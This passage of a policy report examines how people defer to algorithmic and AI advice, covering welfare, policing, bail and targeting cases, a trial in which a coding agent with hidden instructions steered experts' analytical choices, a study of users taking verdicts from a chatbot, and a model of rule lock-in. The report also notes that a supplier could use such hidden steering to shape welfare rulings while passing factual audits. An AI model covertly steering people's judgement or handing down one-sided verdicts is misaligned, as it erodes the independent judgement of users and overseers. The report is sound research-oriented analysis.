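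*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (*New York Times*, 2024) describes Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low-risk. The officer accepted the rating, and Hemid's husband killed her seven weeks later. A judicial review covered 98 women who were killed after VioGén assessed them. The system had rated 55 of them as having negligible or low risk.

Neither figure proves that officers deferred too much. Most women in the system have low ratings, so many deaths could occur in that group even if its members were at less risk than others. The rating also already reflects part of the officers' judgement, because they answer the questions themselves. An officer who is worried about a woman may give answers that raise her rating, and then have no reason to change it.

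Officers in Spain may still find errors hard to catch, because they and the software both depend heavily on what a frightened woman says in one interview. If she leaves out a threat, both may underestimate the danger, and rereading her answers won't reveal the threat. The call screeners, by contrast, had records they could compare with the score.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Someone who overrides a system can introduce a bias of their own. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs about a group. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for this in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using predictions of the teachers' performance. Some thought the predictions came from an algorithm, and others thought they came from a human expert.

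People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either of the first two experiments, which had 605 and 904 participants. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently made headlines, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, and the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. The direct evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from members of the public, not officials.

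Court records show a similar pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Albright in which Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more. In Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the tool's advice would predict. In Allegheny County, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that differences in how screeners followed the score made racial gaps worse.

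Human review may also fail to remove bias already in the system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or one that discriminated by gender. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased but still affected by the professionals' own prejudices.

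In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. But discrimination is hard to see one case at a time, even for someone looking for it. Suppose a system recommends 60 of every 100 qualified men and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. Each rejected woman looks like one of the many qualified people who didn't get the job. The problem becomes obvious only when someone compares the totals, which a person approving individual recommendations may never see.

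### When the agency removes the review

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm mainly because the government took staff out of the decision, not because staff deferred to a computer. The scheme identified people whose welfare payments didn't match their tax records. Previously, staff had investigated such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for payslips. From 2015, the government increasingly left welfare recipients to explain the mismatches themselves. If recipients did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

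This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 across all 26 fortnights, so the system calculates that the student had A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. A caseworker with the payslips would see the mistake at once.

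A federal court found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that removing human involvement was a key cause of the harm. Some staff had recognised the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned her superiors about wrong debts. She had no power to stop the system, even though she did not defer to it.

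The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to classify. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to choose which benefit claims officials should check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the selected claims but were not told why the model had scored them as risky, so they had little basis for judging the scores.

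Both the model and the authority's strict reading of the law caused harm. Under that reading, parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves could lose the whole year's benefit. An official might therefore have correctly found a missing payment of a few hundred euros and then demanded thousands back. Courts accepted this reading for years. A Dutch parliamentary committee (2020), in *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

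A single Dutch case could therefore fail in at least three ways. An official might defer to an unexplained score, the model might flag the wrong families for review, or the official might correctly apply an unjust rule. More careful checking by officials would have addressed the first failure but done little about the other two.

### Targeting in the Iran war

Military targeting can leave little time for review. *Newsweek* reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026). One person checking 1,000 targets in that time would have less than 90 seconds for each. But many people would share the work, and planners may have checked some targets beforehand, so the rate alone doesn't show how carefully the targets were reviewed.

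A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. A careful reviewer with an outdated file could still approve such a strike, but someone who ignored a warning had the evidence needed to stop it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, *Outlook India*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November 2026, so nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much deference contributed.

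### The conditions in each case

The table compares the conditions under which people reviewed each system's output. The cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. But reviewers had the clearest independent source of information in Allegheny County, where review worked best. None of the bail systems gave judges full feedback, because a judge never learns how a defendant would have behaved under a different decision.

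| Case | Time | Independent information | Authority to override | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | A few minutes by phone | Limited; mostly from the officer who reported the score | Full; a short reason was enough | Partial |
| Dane County bail | A court hearing | Yes, from the hearing | Full | Partial |
| Utah bail | No hearing; online review | Limited; a short police statement and records | Full | Partial |
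| Allegheny County calls | Enough to look up records | Yes, the call and a separate records system | Yes; a supervisor had to approve some overrides | Only on families they investigated |
| VioGén | A police interview | Limited; the same interview supplied the answers | Officers could only raise the risk level | Mainly when a woman reported new violence |
| Robodebt | No routine review | Payslips, if the recipient could find them | Little or none for front-line staff | Complaints, which managers failed to act on |
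| Dutch childcare benefits | Unclear | Parents' documents, but no reasons for the score | Limited by a strict reading of the law | Objections and appeals, which failed for years |
| Iran targeting | Unclear; more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Unclear; reportedly outdated in the Minab strike | Unclear | Pentagon findings unpublished |

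## Can people still interpret when no answer is plainly right?

A call screener in Allegheny County could look up a family's records and see that a score was wrong. A caseworker deciding whether three nights a week counts as "living together" can't settle the question that way, because even if every figure in the file is correct, the caseworker still has to decide what the rule means.

### Vehicles in the park

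The standard example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle. But as Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart thought that a "penumbra" of uncertain cases surrounds the clear ones at a rule's core. *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives the example of a wheelchair. It has wheels and carries a person, so the word "vehicle" doesn't settle the matter, and someone has to decide what the rule is for. The wheelchair can probably come in if the rule exists to protect walkers from traffic, but perhaps not if it exists to protect a fragile lawn.

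Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, thought that even the core was less clear than it looked. Schauer recounts Fuller's example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, yet few people would think the rule was meant to keep out a monument. Fuller concluded that the words of a rule can never determine an outcome by themselves. That may go too far, but a reviewer who stops to think only when a word is vague will miss cases like the truck, where the word clearly applies but the rule was probably not meant to.

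Officials could avoid much of this work by fixing a definition in advance, such as "anything with wheels", but they would then turn away wheelchairs for the sake of certainty. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that this kind of trade-off was Hart's main concern. On that reading, Hart wanted judges to have discretion because it leads to better decisions, not because language forces it on them. A welfare office that programs "three or more nights" into its software has therefore made a policy choice, even if nobody there saw it as one.

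The Pomona College notes also describe what critics fear from a judge who ignores a rule's purpose. The judge might notice that every past case involved something with four wheels that ran on land under its own power, and so let helicopters land in the park but ban large battery-powered toy cars. A scoring system trained on past fraud findings can make a similar mistake by treating irregular income as a sign of dishonesty. A language model can do better because it can discuss what a rule is for. But a caseworker who reads a model's sensible interpretation may see no need to form their own.

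### What the software has already decided

Software often starts interpreting a claim before the caseworker opens it. Suppose the claimant's partner sleeps at the flat three nights a week, rents a room elsewhere and pays for some of the groceries. One summary might read "partner stays regularly and contributes to household costs", and another "partner rents a room elsewhere and visits". Both are accurate, but each omits facts that would support the other interpretation.

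A category goes further than a summary, because filing the claim under "undeclared partner" settles the legal question that the caseworker is supposed to decide. That interpretation is even harder to see in a score. If developers trained the system to predict which claims investigators would find fraudulent, the score of 87 partly reflects how those investigators read "live together". The caseworker could recover the missing facts by reading the original documents, but the office probably bought the software to save that time.

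An AI's prior beliefs can also affect what it reports. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) first measured what models believed about each topic, then gave agents identical numbers but changed which topic the numbers were said to describe. In all three domains tested, agents reached an affirmative conclusion most often when the framing fitted those beliefs, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it went against them.

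This may be reasonable, since someone with good reason to doubt a claim should want stronger evidence for it. The study found only suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, in which an agent works towards the conclusion it favours. But decision records rarely include the agent's beliefs, so a caseworker reviewing a finding that the evidence "points to a shared household" can't tell how much of it came from the file and how much from the model's existing assumptions about couples.

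### An agent with a coin-flip opinion

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with a randomised trial of 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

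The data described a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory programme for its members. Participants had to estimate the programme's effect on farms and recommend expanding or ending it. In doing so, they faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options. The last column of this table adds what an analyst might consider when choosing between them.

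| Decision | Options | What the choice could depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per amount spent on running the farm | Whether the cooperative cares more about output or cost |
| Comparison | Compare farms' results after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much each group changed over time | Which assumption about the farms is easier to believe |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Whether the aim is to judge the existing programme or predict the effect of a wider one |
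| Weighting | Each farm equally, or by how much it produces | Whether a small farm should count as much as a large one |
| Recommendation | Expand, or discontinue | How much benefit would justify the cost |

These decisions resemble the one about the wheelchair because each depends partly on what the programme is for. They can also reverse the result. Suppose enrolled farms grew 10 percent more per hectare but spent 15 percent more to do it. The programme worked if the outcome is yield per hectare, but not if it is yield per dollar, which fell by about 4 percent.

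A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and decision. Participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so without any influence from the agent, participants would have matched it about half the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that people chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Assuming nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72 percent of the decisions.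 The other 28 percent would have gone the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent by chance, which brings the total to 86 percent.

Participants who had already taken a side still switched 60 percent of the time when the agent argued for the other. The researchers estimated that the agent's leaning raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points.

The agent's leaning had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The researchers also tested whether the leaning led people to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110). With only 50 participants making one recommendation each, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

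The agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. Its leanings on those four decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The analysis was exploratory and had only about three participants for each of the sixteen possible combinations of leanings, which were set by coin flips. But the explanation is plausible, because an analyst who has accepted the agent's measure, method, sample and weighting may have little left to decide, even if they follow the resulting estimate independently.

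### Persuaded or deferring?

A good argument ought to change people's minds. If an analyst hears the case for counting each farm equally, thinks about it and agrees, they have made their own assessment rather than deferred. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

Some participants' behaviour looks like going along with the agent. On 39 percent of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. On 77 percent, the agent stated its preference before they had taken a side, and KIberblick notes that many probably had no opinion by then. The 60 percent who switched sides are harder to classify, because it is reasonable to give up a view after hearing a good objection.

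When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. This doesn't show that the arguments convinced them, because people who accept an option for convenience also repeat its arguments when they later need a reason. A trial could distinguish the two explanations by giving some analysts the agent's preference without any argument. If they followed it as often as analysts who saw the arguments, the arguments probably had little effect.

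Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. This is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it sounds, because someone asked why they chose yield per hectare will naturally give a reason rather than explain how they came across it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and only 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's headline, experts follow the agent without noticing. That probably describes some participants, but these answers can't show it. It is more telling that nobody suspected someone had chosen the agent's position in advance, and that participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

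Even if people were honestly persuaded, they may not have weighed both options, because the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. Most of the same people would apparently have accepted the opposite case if the coins had landed differently.

The trial may exaggerate what happens in ordinary work, because the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. Without that instruction, an agent might mention both options or express a milder preference, but it wouldn't be neutral. When the researchers didn't tell an agent which side to take, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Coin flips would produce any particular set of five about 3 percent of the time.

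The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a weakness, because registration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing an analysis for its result, though a 72-point difference is hard to explain that way. The participants' inexperience is a bigger limitation. They knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agricultural economist might have firm views on whether yield per hectare is the right measure, and an experienced caseworker might have firm views on what "live together" means, as well as official guidance and past rulings to consult.

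The coin flips allow a comparison between the two leanings, but not between working with an agent and working without one, so they can't show whether the agent made the analyses better or worse overall. If an agent prevents errors, an organisation that bans it to protect independent judgement might get analyses that are more independent but contain more mistakes.

### Over-reliance without a wrong answer

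The usual definition of over-reliance, accepting wrong recommendations, doesn't work here, because an analyst who accepts a defensible option hasn't accepted a wrong one.

One substitute is to ask whether the decision would have changed if the agent had favoured the other option. The coin flip measured this, but only across the group. It can't show that a particular analyst deferred, since anyone who chose the agent's option might have chosen it anyway. It also doesn't show how much influence would be too much. For example, if two restaurants are equally good, letting a friend choose every time does no harm.

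The choice of restaurant affects only the people eating there, whereas an interpretation of "live together" affects everyone who makes a claim. Suppose an appeals panel has three members who judge independently, and each is equally likely to read the rule strictly or generously. They will disagree in 75 percent of cases. Now suppose the same agent advises all three and always favours the strict reading, and each member separately follows its advice 86 percent of the time. They will disagree in only about 36 percent of cases. The rule is as ambiguous as before, but much of the disagreement that would have revealed the ambiguity is gone.

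The same can happen across a field of research. In a report on its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic warns that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society. Suppose a hundred analysts work separately, and half measure yield per hectare while the rest measure yield per dollar. Readers can see that the conclusion depends on the measure. But if nearly all the analysts use the measure recommended by the same agent, their agreement looks like confirmation. A leaning that shapes thousands of decisions may also affect the rules that later systems follow.

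Ordinary quality control is unlikely to catch choices that an analyst barely considered. Turner points out that an analysis can rest on such choices and still look sound, with correct code and calculations, so a supervisor who checks for mistakes will find none. KIberblick reports that the researchers draw a related conclusion about signatures. Organisations usually treat an expert's signature as proof of independent judgement, but the signature is less reliable proof when an agent has supplied the judgement.

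Someone could also exploit this deliberately. The researchers used hidden instructions and an honest agent to steer 50 professionals, and none of them noticed. A software supplier that wanted welfare offices to read a rule strictly could do the same without false statements, and its software would pass an audit for factual accuracy.

### When people ask for the verdict

Unlike the analysts, people who use chatbots in private life often ask to be told what to think. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, studied this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude over a week in December 2025.

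The researchers used a standard that doesn't require knowing the right answer. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it leads them to false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. They usually couldn't see what happened to users afterwards, so they mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion. For value judgements, a severe rating meant that a user systematically handed moral questions to the AI, with statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

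Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076 percent rate would mean about 76,000 cases a day.

The rates varied widely by subject and were highest where judgement calls are most common. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 percent for healthcare and for society and culture, and less than 1 percent for software development. Software made up about 40 percent of use, which keeps the overall average low.

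In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back on the answer. Claude often gave one, labelling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. In other conversations, users asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives and appeared to send them unchanged. Some came back and expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

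The study found signs that beliefs were actually distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations and actions in 0.018 percent, but found none for value judgements. These low rates are only mildly reassuring, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. A person who had fully adopted the AI's view of their marriage would see no harm to reveal.

An AI model also did the rating. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this standard is loose on a scale with only four levels. It counted the two as agreeing even when the model chose "moderate" and a person would have chosen "mild". The exact rates are therefore less certain than the differences between subjects.

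In a separate set of chats that users had chosen to rate, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have sent in ratings. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings could end up encouraging the behaviour, even though users might later regret it.

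Sharma and colleagues stress that deference isn't harmful in itself. Children defer to parents and patients to doctors, often sensibly. Their standard doesn't transfer neatly to public offices. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner should follow their own values, but a caseworker who decides whether a couple "live together" by their own views on marriage is misusing the job. The caseworker has to ask what the legislature wanted and what treats claimants fairly. An office would need a different test, such as whether the caseworker can explain how the rule's purpose applies to this household and give the best case for the other reading.

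### Should people judge even if an AI would judge as well?

If an AI could interpret "live together" as well as a good caseworker, it isn't obvious how anyone would know. An office can check fraud predictions against what investigators later find. In an open case, it can only do something like check whether the AI matches experienced officials, or whether people who read both decisions are persuaded that the AI's is at least as good. Both tests need people who can still interpret the rule themselves, which is a reason to keep some human interpreters in practice, though not to assign one to every claim.

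A more basic argument is that deciding well doesn't give anyone the right to decide. When a rule leaves a case open, whoever settles it makes a choice on the public's behalf. A wise stranger couldn't walk into the welfare office and start ruling on claims, however good the rulings were. Officials can rule on them because the law appoints them, courts can correct them, and voters can replace the government they serve.

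Defenders of AI judges can accept all of this. Legislatures already delegate open questions to agencies, and they could delegate some to an AI system while making a minister answerable for it and giving claimants a right of appeal. The argument from authority shows that someone must authorise the interpreter and answer for what it does, but it doesn't show that the interpreter must be human.

Dignity might be a reason to have a person decide. A claimant who could lose their home may feel entitled to a decision by someone who understands what that would be like. Some people will find this decisive, while others will prefer the quicker or more generous decision, whoever makes it. Sharma and colleagues make a related argument that people must discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them even if it is meant to help. This is persuasive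 for private decisions such as ending a relationship, but less so in the welfare office, where a human caseworker also substitutes their own judgement for the claimant's.

One argument against reserving judgement for people is that they judge unevenly. Two families with identical living arrangements can get different answers because different caseworkers handled their claims. The bail studies found that judges varied widely in how well they used discretion, and some overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. A single system could treat like cases alike. An office could also test the system on thousands of invented households before using it on real claims, which nobody can do with a caseworker. Human judgement also takes time, and a family waiting for rent money may have little use for a thoughtful interpretation that arrives six months late.

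Consistency has a drawback when the question is open, because it applies one contestable reading to everyone. Disagreement between caseworkers is unfair to the families who lose out, but it also leads to appeals that make a court or legislature examine the rule. An agency that wants consistency could instead publish its own definition of "live together", which claimants could challenge. It could also use several AI models that tend toward different readings, although models tend to make similar mistakes and may well share assumptions.

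If caseworkers adopted the system's reading as often as the analysts did, they would mostly be approving its decisions, even if the final decision were formally theirs. That could be worse than open automation, since claimants and courts would believe that a person had weighed the case. The argument for human judges therefore depends on giving them enough time and independence to disagree. The expense is easier to justify for a decision that will guide many later ones, such as a first ruling on whether three nights is enough, than for a small, routine claim that a person would reconsider on appeal.

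This division of labour requires someone to sort the open cases from the routine ones. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a version of this problem. An agent can fill some gaps in its instructions by looking things up, but it has to recognise which gaps are "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle". Anthropic trains Claude to pause when a task is ambiguous, and says that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

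Asking more often helps only if the agent asks about the right things. Whether to weight farms equally can look like a technical detail, and Fuller's truck looks like an easy case until someone asks what the rule is for. If a welfare office sends its caseworkers only the claims the software marks as open, the software has already done some of the interpreting, so the caseworkers would need to read some of the supposedly clear claims as well.

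## Who changes the rules when AI systems learn from past decisions?

A caseworker who decides that three nights a week doesn't count as "living together" settles one family's claim. If the office later trains its software on old files, that decision also affects other families. Deferring to the software can then let individual mistakes through and also affect whether the rule ever changes.

### Three ways a rule changes

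The most visible way to change a rule is *enactment*, in which a legislature passes a statute or an agency issues a regulation. An enacted rule might, for example, define living together as spending five or more nights a week at the same address.

A rule can also change by *reinterpretation* while its words stay the same. One tribunal decides that a partner who rents a room elsewhere doesn't live with the claimant, another tribunal follows it, and some years later lawyers treat the point as settled. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes the common law, which judges build up through their decisions, as changing this way. The steps can be so small that no single case merits mention in a textbook.

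Everyday practice can change a rule without a ruling. Officials might stop asking about partners who stay at weekends. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, point out that the rule people enforce can differ from the official one, even for a numerical speed limit, whose enforcement may depend on whether visibility was poor or children were nearby. Some rules of practice have no obvious use. The Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers, though a cold arrow works too. They mock the one man who uses bright feathers. A system that learned only what makes an arrow fly would break their rules, and one that copied everything might continue a custom after the Awá had dropped it.

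### How a change reaches the software

A system *tracks* a rule if its outputs follow the rule as it appears in the system's data, texts or instructions. Different kinds of system pick up different changes to a rule.

| | Trained on past decisions | Consults current legal texts | Follows the developer's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | After officials have applied the new law in enough cases and someone retrains the system | Once someone adds the new law to the texts | When the developer rewrites the instructions |
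| Reinterpretation | When enough decisions use the new reading | When someone adds the ruling to the texts | When the developer adopts the new reading |
| Everyday practice | When it shows up in enough decisions, whether or not anyone approved it | Usually never, because no text records it | Only if the developer notices it and agrees |
| Who holds the power of change | Officials who decide cases, and whoever selects the training data | Legislators and courts, and whoever maintains the texts and decides how the system reads them | The developer, and any customer who can add instructions |

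In the first kind of system, thousands of officials share the power to change the rule, though most of them probably don't know it. Someone who removes a year of files from the training data may have more influence than any single official.

Legislators and courts keep more control over a system that consults current texts, but its designers have some too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices designers face, including whether the system should follow a law's plain words or its purpose, which alone could settle the three-night cases.

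When an AI system follows its developer's instructions, a company has the power to change the rules. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. Kolt and colleagues object that the choices behind such documents are often opaque and get too little public input or scrutiny.

Many systems now combine three sources of guidance. A language model has learned from old judgments in training, follows its developer's instructions and may be able to look up the current statute. If the old judgments favour one reading of the statute and a new ruling favours another, a caseworker may be unable to tell which of them shaped the model's answer.

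### A model of blocked change

A simple model shows how deference can keep a system trained on past decisions from changing. The model is an illustration created for this report, not a published result.

Suppose an office has two defensible readings of "live together". Under the old one, three nights a week counts, and under the new one it doesn't. The software recommends whichever reading was used in most recent decisions, which at the start is the old one. A share *d* of caseworkers follow the recommendation whatever they think, and the rest go by their own view. In each group, a share *s* favour the new reading. All caseworkers handle the same number of claims.

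Only caseworkers who favour the new reading and also act on their own view will apply it, so it wins a share (1 − *d*)*s* of decisions. The software switches only when

(1 − *d*)*s* > ½, which means *s* > 1 / [2(1 − *d*)]

| Share who follow the software regardless (*d*) | Support the new reading needs (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% |
| 0.1 | More than about 56% |
| 0.3 | More than about 71% |
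| 0.4 | More than about 83% |
| 0.5 or higher | No level is enough |

When *d* is 0.5, the software keeps recommending the old reading even if every caseworker favours the new one, because half of them still apply the old one.

A manager would not see the problem in the office's own statistics. If *d* is 0.3 and 60 percent of caseworkers favour the new reading, only 42 percent of decisions follow it. The statistics would show a 58 percent majority for the old reading, even though most caseworkers reject it.

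Once the software has switched, it helps keep the new reading in place in the same way. When *d* is 0.3, the software keeps its current recommendation as long as support for the new reading is between about 29 and 71 percent. Two offices whose staff hold identical opinions could therefore apply different rules indefinitely because they started with different files.

Realistic values of *d* vary a lot. The professionals who chose an agent's option 86 percent of the time would have a *d* of about 0.72, well past the point where change stops, though many of them probably had no firm view to give up. In Dane County, the advice raised the judge's agreement with the tool only from 70 to 76 percent. That gives a *d* of about 0.2, which raises the support needed for change to 62.5 percent.

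### Loosening the assumptions

A new statute should override all this, but the software may take a while to reflect it. Suppose the software recommends whichever reading was more common in the last 36 months of decisions, and every decision used the old reading until a statute adopted the new one. If every caseworker applied the statute at once, the software would still recommend the old reading for 18 months. If 30 percent of caseworkers kept following the software, the delay would be nearly 26 months, and if half did, the software would never switch. In the meantime it would be recommending unlawful decisions. The office could fix this by discarding the old files, but only if someone realised that the statute affected the software.

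An office that records overrides could also count each one with written reasons as more than one decision. A weight of (1 + *d*)/(1 − *d*) cancels the effect of deference, so that the new reading again needs the support of just over half of the caseworkers. The weight is about 1.9 when *d* is 0.3, and 3 when *d* is 0.5. But the office has to know *d* to set the weight. If it used a weight of 3 when nobody was deferring, just over a quarter of the caseworkers could switch the software to the new reading, and the others could then override it and switch it back.

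An appeal can immediately change how a rule is interpreted, even if few caseworkers support the change. But claimants have no reason to appeal a decision that is too generous. Crootof makes this point about automated welfare systems, which people challenge when the systems interpret the requirements too strictly. Appeals are therefore more likely to remove a harsh interpretation than a lenient one.

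The office could also withhold the recommendation on some randomly chosen claims. If the software learned only from those claims, deference would no longer affect the threshold, which would return to 50 percent. If it learned from all the claims, withholding would help much less. With *d* at 0.5 and the recommendation withheld on one claim in ten, the new reading would still need about 91 percent support.

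### Technological-legal lock-in

All of these remedies depend on someone using them. Crootof, who later co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, gives several reasons to doubt that courts would. The law needs to be stable, so that similar cases get similar results, but it also has to change as society does. Crootof argues that translating rules and procedures into software would keep the law stable but make it harder to change, and calls this *technological-legal lock-in*.

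Some obstacles are ordinary, such as bureaucratic inertia and lobbying by concentrated interest groups. Crootof also describes a possible "technological deep state" that resists a new administration's policies.

Software is also harder to see than a statute. People can find out that a legislature has passed a law, but they may not notice that an online form has no box for their kind of household. Crootof compares this to the highways, railway tracks and zoning that American communities used after 1948 to reinforce segregation. The effects have lasted, but people easily forget that they were created deliberately, and the continuing segregation can look like a matter of choice.

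A system that learns from past data won't update itself. Amazon's program for reviewing CVs learned to penalise women because its training data reflected who had succeeded at the company before. Crootof thinks courts would need a duty to retrain their systems often, a planned expiry date for each system, and a budget for both. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Crootof cites, has proposed replacing AI judges every three years.

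Crootof argues that human judges may fail to correct for outdated software even though their own views change with society's, because courts would keep the override for unusual cases, while a change in society makes the ordinary results look unfair. If most people came to think that couples with separate homes shouldn't lose housing support, for example, a caseworker would see dozens of unfair recommendations a month, none of them unusual. Judges may also come to see the software's limits as the natural way to do things, lose some of their skill, or give way to colleagues who would rather apply fixed rules than weigh values.

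Crootof accepts that permanence can be useful, as when Odysseus chose to be tied to the mast or when societies adopt constitutions that are hard to amend. But a company with its own interests often decides what to make permanent, and even an elected legislature making that decision would be favouring its own views over those of later legislatures.

Crootof is making a prediction, and doesn't identify a court whose law stopped developing because of AI. The prediction dates from 2019, before language models could read a new judgment and discuss its reasoning. Such models weaken the point about retraining, but they do little to solve the problems of inertia, hidden rules or an override meant for exceptions.

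### Do institutions survive AI?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, go much further and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", including the rule of law, universities and the free press. They most value institutions' ability to adapt within a stable structure of roles and rules, and argue that AI undermines this ability by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decisions and isolating people.

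Hartzog and Silbey give the example of an insurer that uses an AI filter to choose which medical bills to pay. Patients learn that their costs have gone up but not whether there was a good reason, and people can't contest a rule they can't see. Automatic enforcement also removes the regular occasions that staff have to ask whether a rule is fair when they apply it themselves.

They add that an AI system can't challenge the people in charge, because its objection would carry no weight. They contrast such a system with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Whistleblowers, too, can make an institution reconsider, partly because they have something to lose.

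Part of their case is that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces original ideas. Relying on this claim is risky while the systems keep improving, but the argument about rules doesn't depend on it, because an AI system could produce a better reading of "live together" and still have no authority to adopt it.

The claim that the damage is inevitable is harder to accept. Hartzog and Silbey consider a proposal to allow AI in bureaucracies only with clear human accountability and staff who can verify that it works. They reply that people under pressure to save time or money will weaken these safeguards. That is plausible for an office with forty claims waiting, but their evidence consists largely of individual failures and studies of lost skills. It doesn't show that institutions that use AI carefully decline faster than similar ones without it. In Allegheny County, call screeners used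 a risk tool and still caught many of its mistakes. Hartzog and Silbey also acknowledge that many institutions were already fragile and ineffective, so institutions that use AI should be compared with those, not with ideal ones.

### Can the law keep the software up to date?

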